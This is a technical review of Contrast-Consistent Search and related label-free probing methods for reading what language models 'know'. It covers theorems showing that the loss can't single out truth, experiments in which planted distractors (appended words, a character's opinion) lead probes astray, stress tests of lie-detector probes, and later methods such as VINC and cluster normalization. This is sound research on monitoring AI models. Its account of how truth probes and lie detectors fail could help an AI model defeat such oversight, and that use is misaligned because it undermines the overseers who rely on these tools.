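In the first two rows, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". It classified nearly every plain statement as true and nearly every negated one as false, which is confident and consistent but useless for telling whether a statement is true. In layer 52, the probe reached a low loss in some other way, but it was no more useful. Roger had seen high accuracy with a high loss, while here the loss was tiny and the accuracy close to chance, so neither loss nor accuracy reliably predicts the other.

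Levinstein and Herrmann did apply normalization, which is meant to prevent this, but it offers much less protection when the probe has a hidden layer. Suppose that, after normalization, plain statements have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and negated ones have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have an average of zero and the same spread in each coordinate, as normalization requires. A linear probe can't separate the groups, but a probe with a hidden layer can, by checking whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

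A linear probe's total before the sigmoid has the same average for both groups, so outputs like 0.968 and 0.035 would require some extreme outliers. The table is therefore weak evidence that ordinary CCS detects negation. The low accuracy is harder to dismiss because Levinstein and Herrmann report similar accuracy across the methods they tried.

CCS may also have failed because the activations didn't separate true from false in a usable way. CCS can only succeed where a labelled probe would, and the paper's labelled classifiers had scored at most 63% on negated sentences from the same datasets, using the same late layers. If the activations were the problem, the experiment shows that CCS can reach near-perfect consistency even without a usable truth signal, which is a serious problem for anyone without labels to check the results.

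### When most of the answers are "No"

Angsten and Hays set out to replicate the original paper and noticed that normalization relies on exactly half of the "Yes" texts being true. In that case, the effect of truth averages out, and subtracting the mean leaves it intact. But if most of the "Yes" texts are false, the mean includes some of the effect of falsehood, and normalization removes that as well.

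The three invented questions below show what can go wrong. Each number is the "Yes" activation minus the "No" activation along the truth direction, so it should be positive when the right answer is "Yes".

| Right answer | Difference before normalization | Difference after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 4 |
| No | −1 | 1 |
| No | −7 | −5 |

The average difference is −2, and normalization subtracts it from each difference. The second question's difference now has the wrong sign, so even a probe that has found the truth direction gets only two out of three right. Angsten and Hays give a similar example with the same result. If every answer were "No" and truth had the same effect each time, all the differences would become zero and no method could recover anything.

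To test how much an uneven split between "Yes" and "No" questions matters in practice, researchers removed some of the "Yes" or "No" questions from the original datasets. CCS was sometimes surprisingly robust. Its performance fell considerably on IMDB once the split reached 20/80, and on RTE once it reached 10/90.

Both accuracy and AUROC fell on IMDB. Subtracting the same amount from every difference doesn't change their order. That alone would lower accuracy but should leave AUROC about the same, and a better cut-off would restore accuracy. The drop in AUROC suggests that CCS was also choosing a worse direction.

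Burns and colleagues avoided the problem because they had the labels needed to balance their datasets. Nobody has such labels for the questions CCS is ultimately meant to answer. Angsten and Hays give the example of asking whether each plan an AI system proposes would be catastrophic for humanity. The answer is hopefully almost always "No", and nobody could balance the dataset without already knowing which plans are catastrophic.

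### A verdict from early 2024

About a year after the paper came out, one alignment researcher reviewed it along with most of this follow-up work. The reviewer had expected CCS to fail and was pleasantly surprised when it didn't. The reviewer credited the paper with bringing the idea of label-free search to a much wider audience and showing that simple experiments could make progress on it, but found the results somewhat overstated and attributed most of the performance to the contrast pairs. The reviewer concluded that CCS in its original form doesn't look like a particularly promising way to find out what a model knows.

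The reviewer ran no new experiments and relied on other people's results, which seem to support the verdict. CCS finds directions that separate right answers from wrong ones, often far better than chance, but PCA finds them about as well, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that either the direction or the answers are correct.

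## What the mathematics of the loss allows

A low CCS loss can't show that a probe has found truth. For any yes/no property of the questions, some probe outputs the answer for that property and has zero loss. Farquhar and colleagues proved this in 2023, along with a second theorem about imperfect probes. Both proofs concern only the loss, so they don't show what a linear probe will find on real activations.

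### Any property will do

Pick a property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others. It could be "the right answer is Yes", "most people would answer Yes" or "the question has an even number of letters". Theorem 1 is about the probe that gives the two halves of each contrast pair these probabilities:

p(x+) = h

p(x−) = 1 − h

To prove that its loss is zero, put these values into the two parts of the loss:

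consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The confidence loss vanishes because h is either 0 or 1, so one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's answer to the question is the usual average:

½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

So the probe reports h, whatever h is. (A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but with large enough weights it gets as close as you like.)

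The theorem holds because the CCS loss scores each pair separately, so the answer to one question doesn't constrain the answer to another. There are 2^600 ways to answer 600 training questions, more than 10^180, and every one of them can have zero loss. With labelled data, a probe can have zero loss only if it gives the labelled answer to every training question.

### "Banana" and "shed"

The exclusive-or of two yes/no properties a and b, written a XOR b or a ⊕ b, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The probe in Theorem 1 is the XOR of h with the property "this text contains the second answer". That property is 0 for x+, so the probe outputs h, and 1 for x−, so the probe outputs 1 − h.

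Farquhar and colleagues illustrated this with film reviews. They built the usual pair of texts for each review, one with the answer "positive" and the other with "negative". They then added "Shed" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Banana" for the rest. Let h be 1 for "Shed". The table compares the original loss of a probe that detects "Shed" with that of the XOR probe.

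| Probe | Last word | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Averaged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shed" alone | Shed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Shed" alone | Banana | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Shed" XOR "negative" | Shed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Shed" XOR "negative" | Banana | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simple detector gives both halves of a pair the same output because they end in the same word, so it has a high loss and can't tell which answer is right. The XOR probe has zero loss, and it calls a review positive whenever the text ends in "Shed". In practice, CCS sometimes learns the XOR probe.

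The XOR probe has the same form as the probe that CCS is supposed to find, and the loss is the same for both. The text "[review] … negative" is true if the review is negative, so the truth of a text is the XOR of "the review is positive" with "the text says negative".

### Imperfect probes

Theorem 2 shows that the loss formula doesn't favor truth over other properties, even at losses above zero, which are the only losses trained probes reach. For any probe p and any property g, there is a probe that reports g and has the same loss as p. It keeps both of p's probabilities wherever p's answer agrees with g, and replaces each with 1 minus itself wherever p's answer disagrees.

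In symbols, if f is the old probe's answer (0 or 1), the new probe is

p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f ⊕ g]

where Farquhar and colleagues extend XOR to probabilities by defining a ⊕ b as (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a. When b is 0 this equals a, and when b is 1 it equals 1 − a.

The consistency loss is the square of p(x+) + p(x−) − 1. Replacing both probabilities only changes the sign of this sum, so the square stays the same. The averaged answer A becomes 1 − A, which moves it to the other side of 0.5. (If A is exactly 0.5 it doesn't move, but that practically never happens.)

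The original confidence loss favours low probabilities, so the replacement can change its value, as it did for the cat question. Theorem 2 therefore needs the symmetrised loss that Farquhar and colleagues use, which squares the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). The replacement only reorders these four numbers, so the smallest stays the same.

### What the theorems leave open

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model were likely to be as consistent as truth. Their claim concerns features the model represents, while Theorem 1 covers every property of the text, whether or not the model represents it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the rival probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Which feature a trained probe picks up depends on the model, the prompt and the optimizer,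 and they see no principled reason to expect any of these to favour knowledge.

They compare their result with an older one about "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate tracks one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can reliably find such a representation from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Suppose two independent factors each follow the standard bell curve. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two different factors that are also independent and follow the same curve. A representation that separates one pair of factors mixes the other pair. The data look identical either way, so, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*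 (2020) points out, even infinite data wouldn't help.

Locatello and colleagues left open the possibility that the task can be done, because real data may have structure that the right assumptions can exploit. CCS might likewise find truth because truth is prominent in the activations, but its success would then depend on the activations rather than on the logic of the loss.

### With enough dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost anything

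On the training questions, the restriction to linear probes often rules out very little. In a plane, a straight line can divide three points into two groups in any way, provided they aren't all on one line. With four points, there is always at least one division that no line can make. If the points form a square, for example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, which is the XOR labelling. Moving one corner out of the plane, into a third dimension, allows a flat boundary to separate the pairs.

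The same happens in thousands of dimensions. Each score we require a probe to give an activation adds one linear equation, w·x + b = score. Burns and colleagues implement b as the weight on an extra coordinate that is always 1, so a probe on d coordinates has d + 1 unknowns. If there are at least as many unknowns as equations, and no activation (with its extra 1) is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for any choice of scores. Mathematicians say that points with no such dependence are in general position.

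Normalization makes the "Yes" activations sum to zero, and the "No" activations as well, so a probe can't give every question the same answer. For n questions, at most 2n − 2 of the 2n activations can be linearly independent. If the activations have at least 2n − 2 coordinates and no other linear dependencies, a probe can still fit any labelling that contains at least one "Yes" and one "No". Scaling up the weights then brings the loss as close to zero as desired.

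Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions in most of their experiments, with about nine wordings of each question. COPA, the smallest dataset, had 300. GPT-J's activations have 4,096 coordinates and T5's have 1,024.

| Training data | Coordinates needed | GPT-J (4,096) | T5 (1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 questions, one wording | 126 | Enough | Enough |
| 300 questions, one wording | 598 | Enough | Enough |
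| 600 questions, one wording | 1,198 | Enough | Too few |
| 600 questions, nine wordings | 10,782 | Too few | Too few |

The guarantee therefore covers their tests with very few examples, but not the main results, for which they trained on all the wordings together. In that setting, a probe could still fit many of the possible labellings, but not all of them. Training CCS on a single wording and a few hundred questions should produce a low training loss even if the activations contain no information about truth.

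A probe that fits an arbitrary labelling this way has only memorized it and will do no better than chance on new questions. So the argument can explain a low training loss, and probably some of the overfitting in Roger's rerun, but not CCS's accuracy on questions outside the training set. A rival like "Shed" can generalize to new questions only if the activations represent it in a form that a linear probe can read.

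### Why subtracting the mean doesn't remove "Shed"

When Farquhar and colleagues published their results, Sam Marks, who had studied labelled probes with Tegmark, questioned how CCS could have learned to detect "Shed", since a detector for the last word has a high loss. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that the probe had learned the XOR of the last word with the answer word. Marks objected that normalization is supposed to remove linear information about the answer word. Shah agreed that it does, but said that it does not remove the XOR.

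If two properties are each written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0, their product is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so it carries the same information as their XOR. Suppose a model's activations have one coordinate for the answer word, one for the last word, and one for the product.

| Text ends in | Activation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Shed | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
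| negative. Shed | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive. Banana | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

The "positive" texts average (1, 0, 0) and the "negative" ones (−1, 0, 0), so subtracting the means removes only the first coordinate. The third remains because "Shed" and "Banana" cancel in the average. A probe with weights (0, 0, 5) then gives the two halves of every pair probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, for a loss below 0.0001. PCA on pair differences has the same problem because subtracting one half of a pair from the other cancels the second coordinate and doubles the third.

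More aggressive normalization wouldn't help, as Shah pointed out. Truth is also a product of the answer word and another feature, so a procedure that removed all such products would remove truth.

### Do models represent XORs?

All of this requires the third coordinate, a direction for the XOR of the two properties, to exist. A model that represents two properties along separate directions doesn't automatically represent their XOR, for the same reason that no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other. Shah suggested that a model might compute the XOR because it's useful. A linear probe can read 14 of the 16 possible yes/no functions of two yes/no properties from their two directions alone, and all 16 if the XOR has its own direction. He was confident about the case in the paper and guessed that the pattern would appear elsewhere, but he didn't claim that it held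 for every pair of features.

Marks thought even this was wildly implausible and ran experiments to prove Shah wrong. He took the plain and negated statements about cities from his work with Tegmark, 1,500 of each, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A model has no obvious use for the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not". He then trained linear probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, at the final full stop, and tested them on the 20% of statements he had held out. (The held-out test matters here, because with 5,120 coordinates and 2,400 training statements a probe could fit any labelling of the training set.)

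Shah was right, and the probes classified the XOR perfectly or almost perfectly. When Marks centred the plain and negated statements separately, as CCS normalization would, probes could no longer detect "not" but could still detect its XORs with "Alice" and with truth. He got similar results for random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Probes' ability to read the XOR seems to depend on something the model learned, rather than on so many dimensions making anything readable by accident. Marks tested this by shuffling the numbers inside each of the model's weight matrices. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not" in the scrambled model, but they did no better than 75% on the XOR of the two. A probe can reach 75% just by detecting whether at least one of them is present, which agrees with the XOR in three of the four combinations.

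I wouldn't conclude that models represent every XOR, though. Another researcher tried the "Alice" test with Amazon reviews on a different model. The preliminary results were above 90% for each property but at most 75% for the XOR.

Theoretical work makes Marks's result less mysterious. If a linear probe can read a, b and "a and b", it can also read the XOR, because

a ⊕ b = a + b − 2(a and b)

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single layer can make the "and" of every pair of features readable with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided only a few features are active at once. Each neuron responds when at least two features from a random subset are active, and averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both a and b gives an estimate of "a and b". According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the number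 of neurons needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors. A model could therefore make many XORs readable without a separate neuron for each.

### Labelled probes have this problem too

Marks had resisted the idea because it seemed to imply that probes should hardly ever transfer. Suppose you train a probe for truth only on sentences about geography. If the model also represents "true XOR about geography", that feature predicts the labels just as well as truth does, because the topic never varies, and the probe will use both. On sentences about other topics, the second feature's relation to truth reverses.

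Negation is one case of this. The direction F that Bürger and colleagues found is the XOR of truth and polarity, and the same calculation applies to the XOR of truth and topic. If the XOR direction is as long as the truth direction, a difference-of-means probe is useless on the new topic. If it is half as long, the probe's scores are 40% smaller than on the old topic but still have the right sign.

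Balancing the training data solved the problem for "not", but nobody can balance a dataset for every property a model might represent. A hundred features have 4,950 pairwise XORs, and about 10^30 XORs of any size. Film reviews are a particular worry because a probe could do quite well by reading the XOR of "contains great" with "says positive", even if the model hadn't worked out anything about the review as a whole.

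Since labelled probes often do transfer, XOR directions are presumably weaker than the basic ones in most cases. Marks's data fit this. "Not" appeared in the first principal component and "Alice" in the third, while their XOR only became visible from about the sixth. Truth probes trained on the "Alice" statements also worked well on the "Bob" ones, although transfer from plain to negated statements was worse. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, offers a reason based on a small network trained to compute the "and" of every pair of inputs. A probe can also read XORs from that network, but it needs larger weights (about 2.4 times as large in Newgas's worked example), so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will usually learn the basic feature instead.

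CCS has no such protection. After normalization, the only features that still distinguish the two halves of a pair are XORs with the answer word, so whether CCS finds truth or another of these features depends only on how prominent each one is.

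## Experiments that plant a competing feature in the text

The theorems prove that probes for other features can reach a low loss, but not that CCS ever finds them in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does by adding a second feature to the text and checking whether the probes picked up that feature or the right answer. In the clearest cases, the probes did not pick up the right answer at all.

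### The shared design

The experiments used three models. T5-11B is one of the six models from the original CCS experiments, T5-FLAN-XXL is the same model after further training to follow instructions, and Chinchilla-70B is a larger model that generates text from left to right. The activations came from the encoder's output in the T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla.

Each experiment compares a default prompt with a modified one. For both prompts, the researchers trained CCS, PCA on pair differences, and k-means, which they used to sort those differences into two clusters. They added an untrained random probe as a lower baseline and logistic regression trained with labels as an upper one. They ran every method from 50 random starts and reported all the results.

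In the first two experiments, each question is randomly assigned one version of the planted text. The planted feature is therefore unrelated to the right answer, so a probe that tracks it perfectly gets about half the questions right. Random assignment is the main strength of the design, because only the added text can explain a large difference between the two prompts.

### Random words at the end

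The first experiment uses the film reviews ending in "Banana" or "Shed". On Chinchilla, all three label-free methods classified sentiment well with the default prompt, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the extra word. PCA and k-means detected the word instead. The CCS runs split into groups, and a substantial number of runs distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

The 50 CCS runs differ only in their starting weights, so those weights determined what each probe learned. Schouten and Bloem later found the same dependence in ordinary datasets, and traced it to pairs whose halves differ in more than one feature. Adding a random word creates such pairs, because the XOR of the added word and the answer word also differs between the halves. Keeping only the run with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, probably wouldn't help. A model can represent a fixed word more cleanly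 than the sentiment of a long review, so the word detector may well have the lower loss.

The planted word wasn't always the more prominent feature. On DBpedia, the topic-classification dataset, PCA and k-means still found the right answers in Chinchilla's activations, while CCS sometimes found the answers and sometimes the word. The planted word also affected results less on T5-FLAN-XXL than on the other two models, although some CCS runs on it learned the word.

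### Alice states her opinion

Film reviews don't normally end with "Banana", so the second experiment plants a more natural feature, a character's opinion. The modified prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After the review comes "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The question "What do you think?" follows, and the prompt ends with "I think it is positive" in one half of the pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

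CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's opinion accurately on Chinchilla but failed to predict the review's sentiment. This time the CCS runs didn't split into groups. The results were the same at every layer the researchers tried.

One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B. T5-FLAN-XXL needed more repetition, so the researchers used five mentions in their main test of that model. When they varied the number of mentions from zero to seven, it eventually showed the same pattern as the others. They suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. This is a fair reason to doubt that the result applies to today's chatbots, which are also instruction-tuned, but it isn't unusual for a chatbot user to keep repeating an opinion.

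Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, reran the experiment on six smaller models and found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion disrupted the search enough that most CCS probes did no better than chance at predicting the sentiment, but only a few predicted her opinion instead.

These probes may not detect an opinion at all. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same results by checking whether two words match. If Alice thinks the review is positive, only the text that ends in "positive" repeats her word. A probe that outputs 1 for a repeated word and 0 otherwise will answer "positive" whenever Alice does. Wording her opinion differently ("Alice loved it") could separate the two explanations.

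CCS fails to find the review's sentiment under either explanation. But which explanation is right matters for the broader worry that a label-free search might find a character's beliefs instead of the model's own, because a word-matching probe would not be evidence for that.

### Alice's opinion is only implied

The third experiment rules out simple word matching, because Alice never gives an opinion on the question being tested. Each prompt contains three worked examples in which she chooses between two topics for a short text. In the default version, she gets all three right. In the modified version, she gets the one about an album right and the two about companies wrong, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". A fourth text follows, and one half of the pair ends with Alice choosing 1, the other with her choosing 2.

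Half of the test texts were about companies. The researchers used only the other half to decide which sign of the probe meant "correct". Otherwise the scoring rule could have reversed a probe's answers and hidden its errors on the company questions.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while doing relatively well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly answered correctly, even about companies. But a plot of the activations showed a clearer split between companies and other topics under the modified prompt, which Farquhar and colleagues take as a sign that PCA and k-means could also have gone wrong.

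This result is much less robust than the first two. The modified prompt didn't mislead the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL, and CCS was only about 60% accurate on the other topics with either prompt on T5-11B. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, none of their CCS probes came close to matching Alice's views, and PCA classified every company question correctly. They think the most likely reason is that smaller models don't represent Alice's bias as clearly.

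But Laurito and colleagues found that the modified prompt did bias the smaller models' own answers, cutting accuracy on company questions from 96% to 39% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to 17% for Llama-3-8B. So in Mistral, label-free probes recovered the right topic while the output often reflected Alice's bias. Burns and colleagues had hoped to show something like this with their misleading prefix, and it is a point in favor of CCS.

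What counts as true in this experiment is also unclear. The text says that Alice chooses 1 or 2, so if she always gets companies wrong, the accurate version is the one in which she chooses the wrong topic. A probe that matches Alice's answers might be tracking whether the whole text is true, or just whether it is likely. Either way, the experiment shows that such a probe can't be relied on to identify the right topic, which is what a CCS user would want.

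### Changing the instructions

The fourth experiment uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, and the task is to classify a given answer as true or false. A "literal" version of the prompt adds instructions to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. A "professor" version presents the same instructions as having been given to a Professor Smith. The wording of both versions comes from TruthfulQA's own experiments, so it wasn't planted to make CCS fail.

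On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on T5-FLAN-XXL, and on T5-11B most results were close to chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge shouldn't be affected by such instructions, and that without labels there is no principled way to choose the best prompt.

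The first part of that argument overlooks the possibility that instructions to avoid myths might change how the model processes the question, so that its activations contain more information about the right answer. Researchers can test this with a labelled probe, whose accuracy should also rise if the activations contain more of this information.

Laurito and colleagues ran the comparison on Mistral-7B. They found TruthfulQA too ambiguous, and their results on it varied too much to support any conclusion, so they switched to CommonClaim, another set of true and false statements.

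| | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Labelled probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The instructions made information about truth easier to find without labels, but they apparently didn't add more of it to the activations, because the labelled probe did equally well with all three prompts. Mistral's answers didn't improve, so anyone choosing a prompt by output quality would have had no reason to pick the professor prompt.

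### CCS and PCA agree with each other

The last experiment compares the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods have accuracies a and b and make their mistakes independently, they should agree on this share of yes-no questions:

expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of questions if their errors were independent. In every case Farquhar and colleagues tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts. They take this as evidence that the consistency rule contributes little, since PCA doesn't use it.

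Agreeing more often than independence predicts is an easy test to pass, however. Suppose both methods get the easiest 60% of questions right and guess separately on the rest. Each is then 80% accurate, but they agree on 80% of questions instead of the predicted 68%, only because some questions are easier than others. Any two reasonable methods that read the same activations would probably pass this test.

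A more direct reason for the two methods to resemble each other is that the confidence loss pulls probes towards high-variance directions, an effect Schouten and Bloem measured on film reviews. Probes trained only on the consistency loss barely aligned with the directions in which the activations vary most. Adding the confidence loss brought the probes closer to these directions, and probes trained on the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance.

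### What a labelled probe finds in the same activations

Labelled logistic regression did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, including those where the label-free methods fell to 50% accuracy. On T5-11B's activations for DBpedia texts with a random word added, it solved the task while every other method stayed near chance. The activations therefore still contained the right answer, but the label-free methods failed to recover it.

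In that comparison, the accuracy reported for logistic regression is on the same questions it was trained on, so the probe could have memorized them. Laurito and colleagues fixed this by holding out 30% of the questions. On Mistral-7B, logistic regression still got 94% on reviews with a random word, compared with 53% for CCS and 51% for PCA. On reviews with Alice's stated opinion, it got 85%, compared with 56% for CCS and 68% for PCA.

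Labels helped because the planted features were unrelated to them. A probe trained with labels can still learn the wrong feature if that feature correlates with truth in its training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing linear probes on datasets that reverse this kind of correlation. In one, the model is told to put the answer to "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, but the right answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In another, worked examples that reward false answers make the false answer more likely than the true one. In the third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. Each probe failed at least one test.

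### Are the planted features too artificial?

Farquhar and colleagues concede that real data wouldn't contain anything like "Banana" and "Shed", and that even the stated opinion is rather artificial. The experiments show that CCS can find the wrong feature, but not how often it does so on ordinary text. They also tried more natural statements, which implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They hoped to show that CCS would detect those beliefs, but mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy.

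In response to the objection that planted features are artificial, they argue that people who use CCS on real data may not know which distractors it contains. For example, some questions might happen to begin with "What" and the rest with "Why". Someone with unlabelled data who hasn't noticed this pattern wouldn't know to check for it, unlike a researcher who had planted it.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, took up the objection with more realistic data and a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They first gave the model maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution. When they added that a professor favored one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points,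 and a change of tense by less than 2.

They then used features that were already in the data. The LIAR dataset contains political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly all methods matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions combined many PCA directions. Fact-checking politicians is hard for a model of this size, so missing knowledge may explain part of this result. That explanation is weaker for online comments. Even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked whether it was toxic about as well as whether it was explicit, or better.

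The researchers also tried to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, without planting a competing feature or choosing one to test. Label-free methods did poorly even with equal numbers of safe and malicious examples. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the researchers attribute this to distractors such as the length of the answer.

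## Later methods that search without labels

CCS can miss the truth because it finds whichever difference between the two halves of a pair is most prominent. Researchers have since tried giving the search more information about truth, removing distracting features beforehand, and replacing the probe with a search over labels. Some of these methods beat CCS by a wide margin on ordinary benchmarks, but none has worked reliably when another feature is more prominent than truth.

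### Rephrasing the question

In spring 2023, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and elsewhere developed VINC, which stands for variance, invariance and negative covariance. It uses the idea that two wordings of the same claim should get similar levels of confidence. For example, anyone who is 90% sure that Paris is in France should be about as sure that Paris is a French city.

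VINC starts from PCA on pair differences, which already favours directions along which the two halves have large and opposite scores. It gives size and opposition separate weights and adds a penalty for scores that change with the wording. Let X and Y be the scores of the two halves along a direction w of length 1, averaged over all phrasings of a statement. VINC looks for the w that maximizes

α·[Var(X) + Var(Y)] − β·V − 2γ·Cov(X, Y)

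Here V is the average variance of the scores among phrasings of the same statement, summed over the two halves. Cov(X, Y) is negative when X and Y tend to have opposite signs. The researchers choose the weights α, β and γ.

The table shows three invented directions with all weights set to 1. Along the truth direction, the halves score 1 and −1 or the reverse. Along the topic direction, both score 2 or both score −2. Along the wording direction, scores switch between 1 and −1 depending on the phrasing, so they average to zero.

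| Direction | Variance | Invariance | Negation consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Topic | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Wording | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

VINC doesn't need CCS's random starts, because every term in its objective is quadratic in w. The whole objective equals wᵀAw for a symmetric matrix A that anyone can compute from the activations. At a maximum, no small rotation of w improves the total, which requires

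Aw = λw

for some number λ. Directions that satisfy this equation are the eigenvectors of A. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ shows that the total for each one is λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest λ. In the table, A has 4, 0 and −2 on its diagonal, and the answer is the truth direction.

The sign ambiguity remains, since −w is a solution whenever w is. When some trusted labels are available, the method can include a fourth term, and this version is called VINC-S. The term favours directions that separate the average true activation from the average false one, and on its own it gives a difference-of-means probe.

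The team tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when a prompt mentions "Bob" and to answer correctly when it mentions "Alice". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on harder Bob questions. VINC-S with its best settings had an average AUROC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for difference of means and 0.611 for PCA on pair differences. Some of this small lead may come from picking the best of many settings.

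Negation consistency made transfer worse, and all the best settings left it out and included variance. This is a problem for the original case for CCS, because negation consistency is the logical property that motivated CCS. The team had suspected that variance would be useless because it has no principled link to truth. When they published the method in 2024, they called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful".

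### Removing the distractor first

Laurito and colleagues changed only the normalization step before CCS or PCA. Their method, cluster normalization, averages the two activations in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and normalizes the "Yes" and "No" halves separately within each group.

The "Banana" and "Shed" reviews show why this can work. Suppose the activations have coordinates for the answer word, the last word, the product of those two, and truth. The two halves of a "Shed" pair average to (0, 1, 0, 0), and those of a "Banana" pair to (0, −1, 0, 0), so the averages form one group per word. The table shows the "Shed" group.

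| Text ends in | Positive review | Negative review | Mean in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Shed | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, 1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1, 0) |

Subtracting each row's mean leaves only the truth coordinate. Ordinary normalization would have left the product as well.

This depends on each group containing both favourable and unfavourable reviews. Both halves of a pair include the whole review, so their average could also reflect which kind it is. If the pairs were grouped by that instead, "positive" would be the right answer throughout one group, and subtracting the group's mean would remove information about truth too. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs pair averages to contain no information about the right answer, and say this seems to hold in practice.

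On Mistral-7B, the method helped a lot with some distractors and not at all with others.

| Prompt | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review plus a random word | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Review plus Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| True or false claim, default prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| True or false claim, professor prompt | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

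The gains on random words held up across six models. Alice's stated opinion also became less of a problem, though only for CCS.

Cluster normalization didn't make the results less dependent on the prompt. The text about Professor Smith is the same for every claim, so the method can't use it to group the claims. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the method can remove distracting features but can't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

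It also failed in a later test with a more realistic distractor. Canavan and colleagues tried it on maths problems in which a professor endorses one of two answers, and it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA. This may be because Alice has only two opinions, which form two clear groups, while the professor names a different number in each problem.

### Looking past the most prominent direction

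A probe can be consistent simply because the activations barely vary along its direction. Schouten and Bloem therefore proposed measuring consistency relative to that variation. One of their two versions minimizes

Var(X + Y) − [Var(X) + Var(Y)] = 2Cov(X, Y)

With only one phrasing per statement, this is VINC's negation-consistency term by itself, and eigenvectors again give the solution directly.

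On nine datasets with Llama-2-7b, the method matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS gave stable results. Elsewhere, its results fell between those of the best and worst CCS runs. It was more reliable than PCA on pair differences when using activations at the full stop; for example, it got 99% of statements about cities right, compared with 51% for PCA. These tests used the same kind of data the probes had trained on, so they don't contradict EleutherAI's finding that negation consistency hurt transfer.

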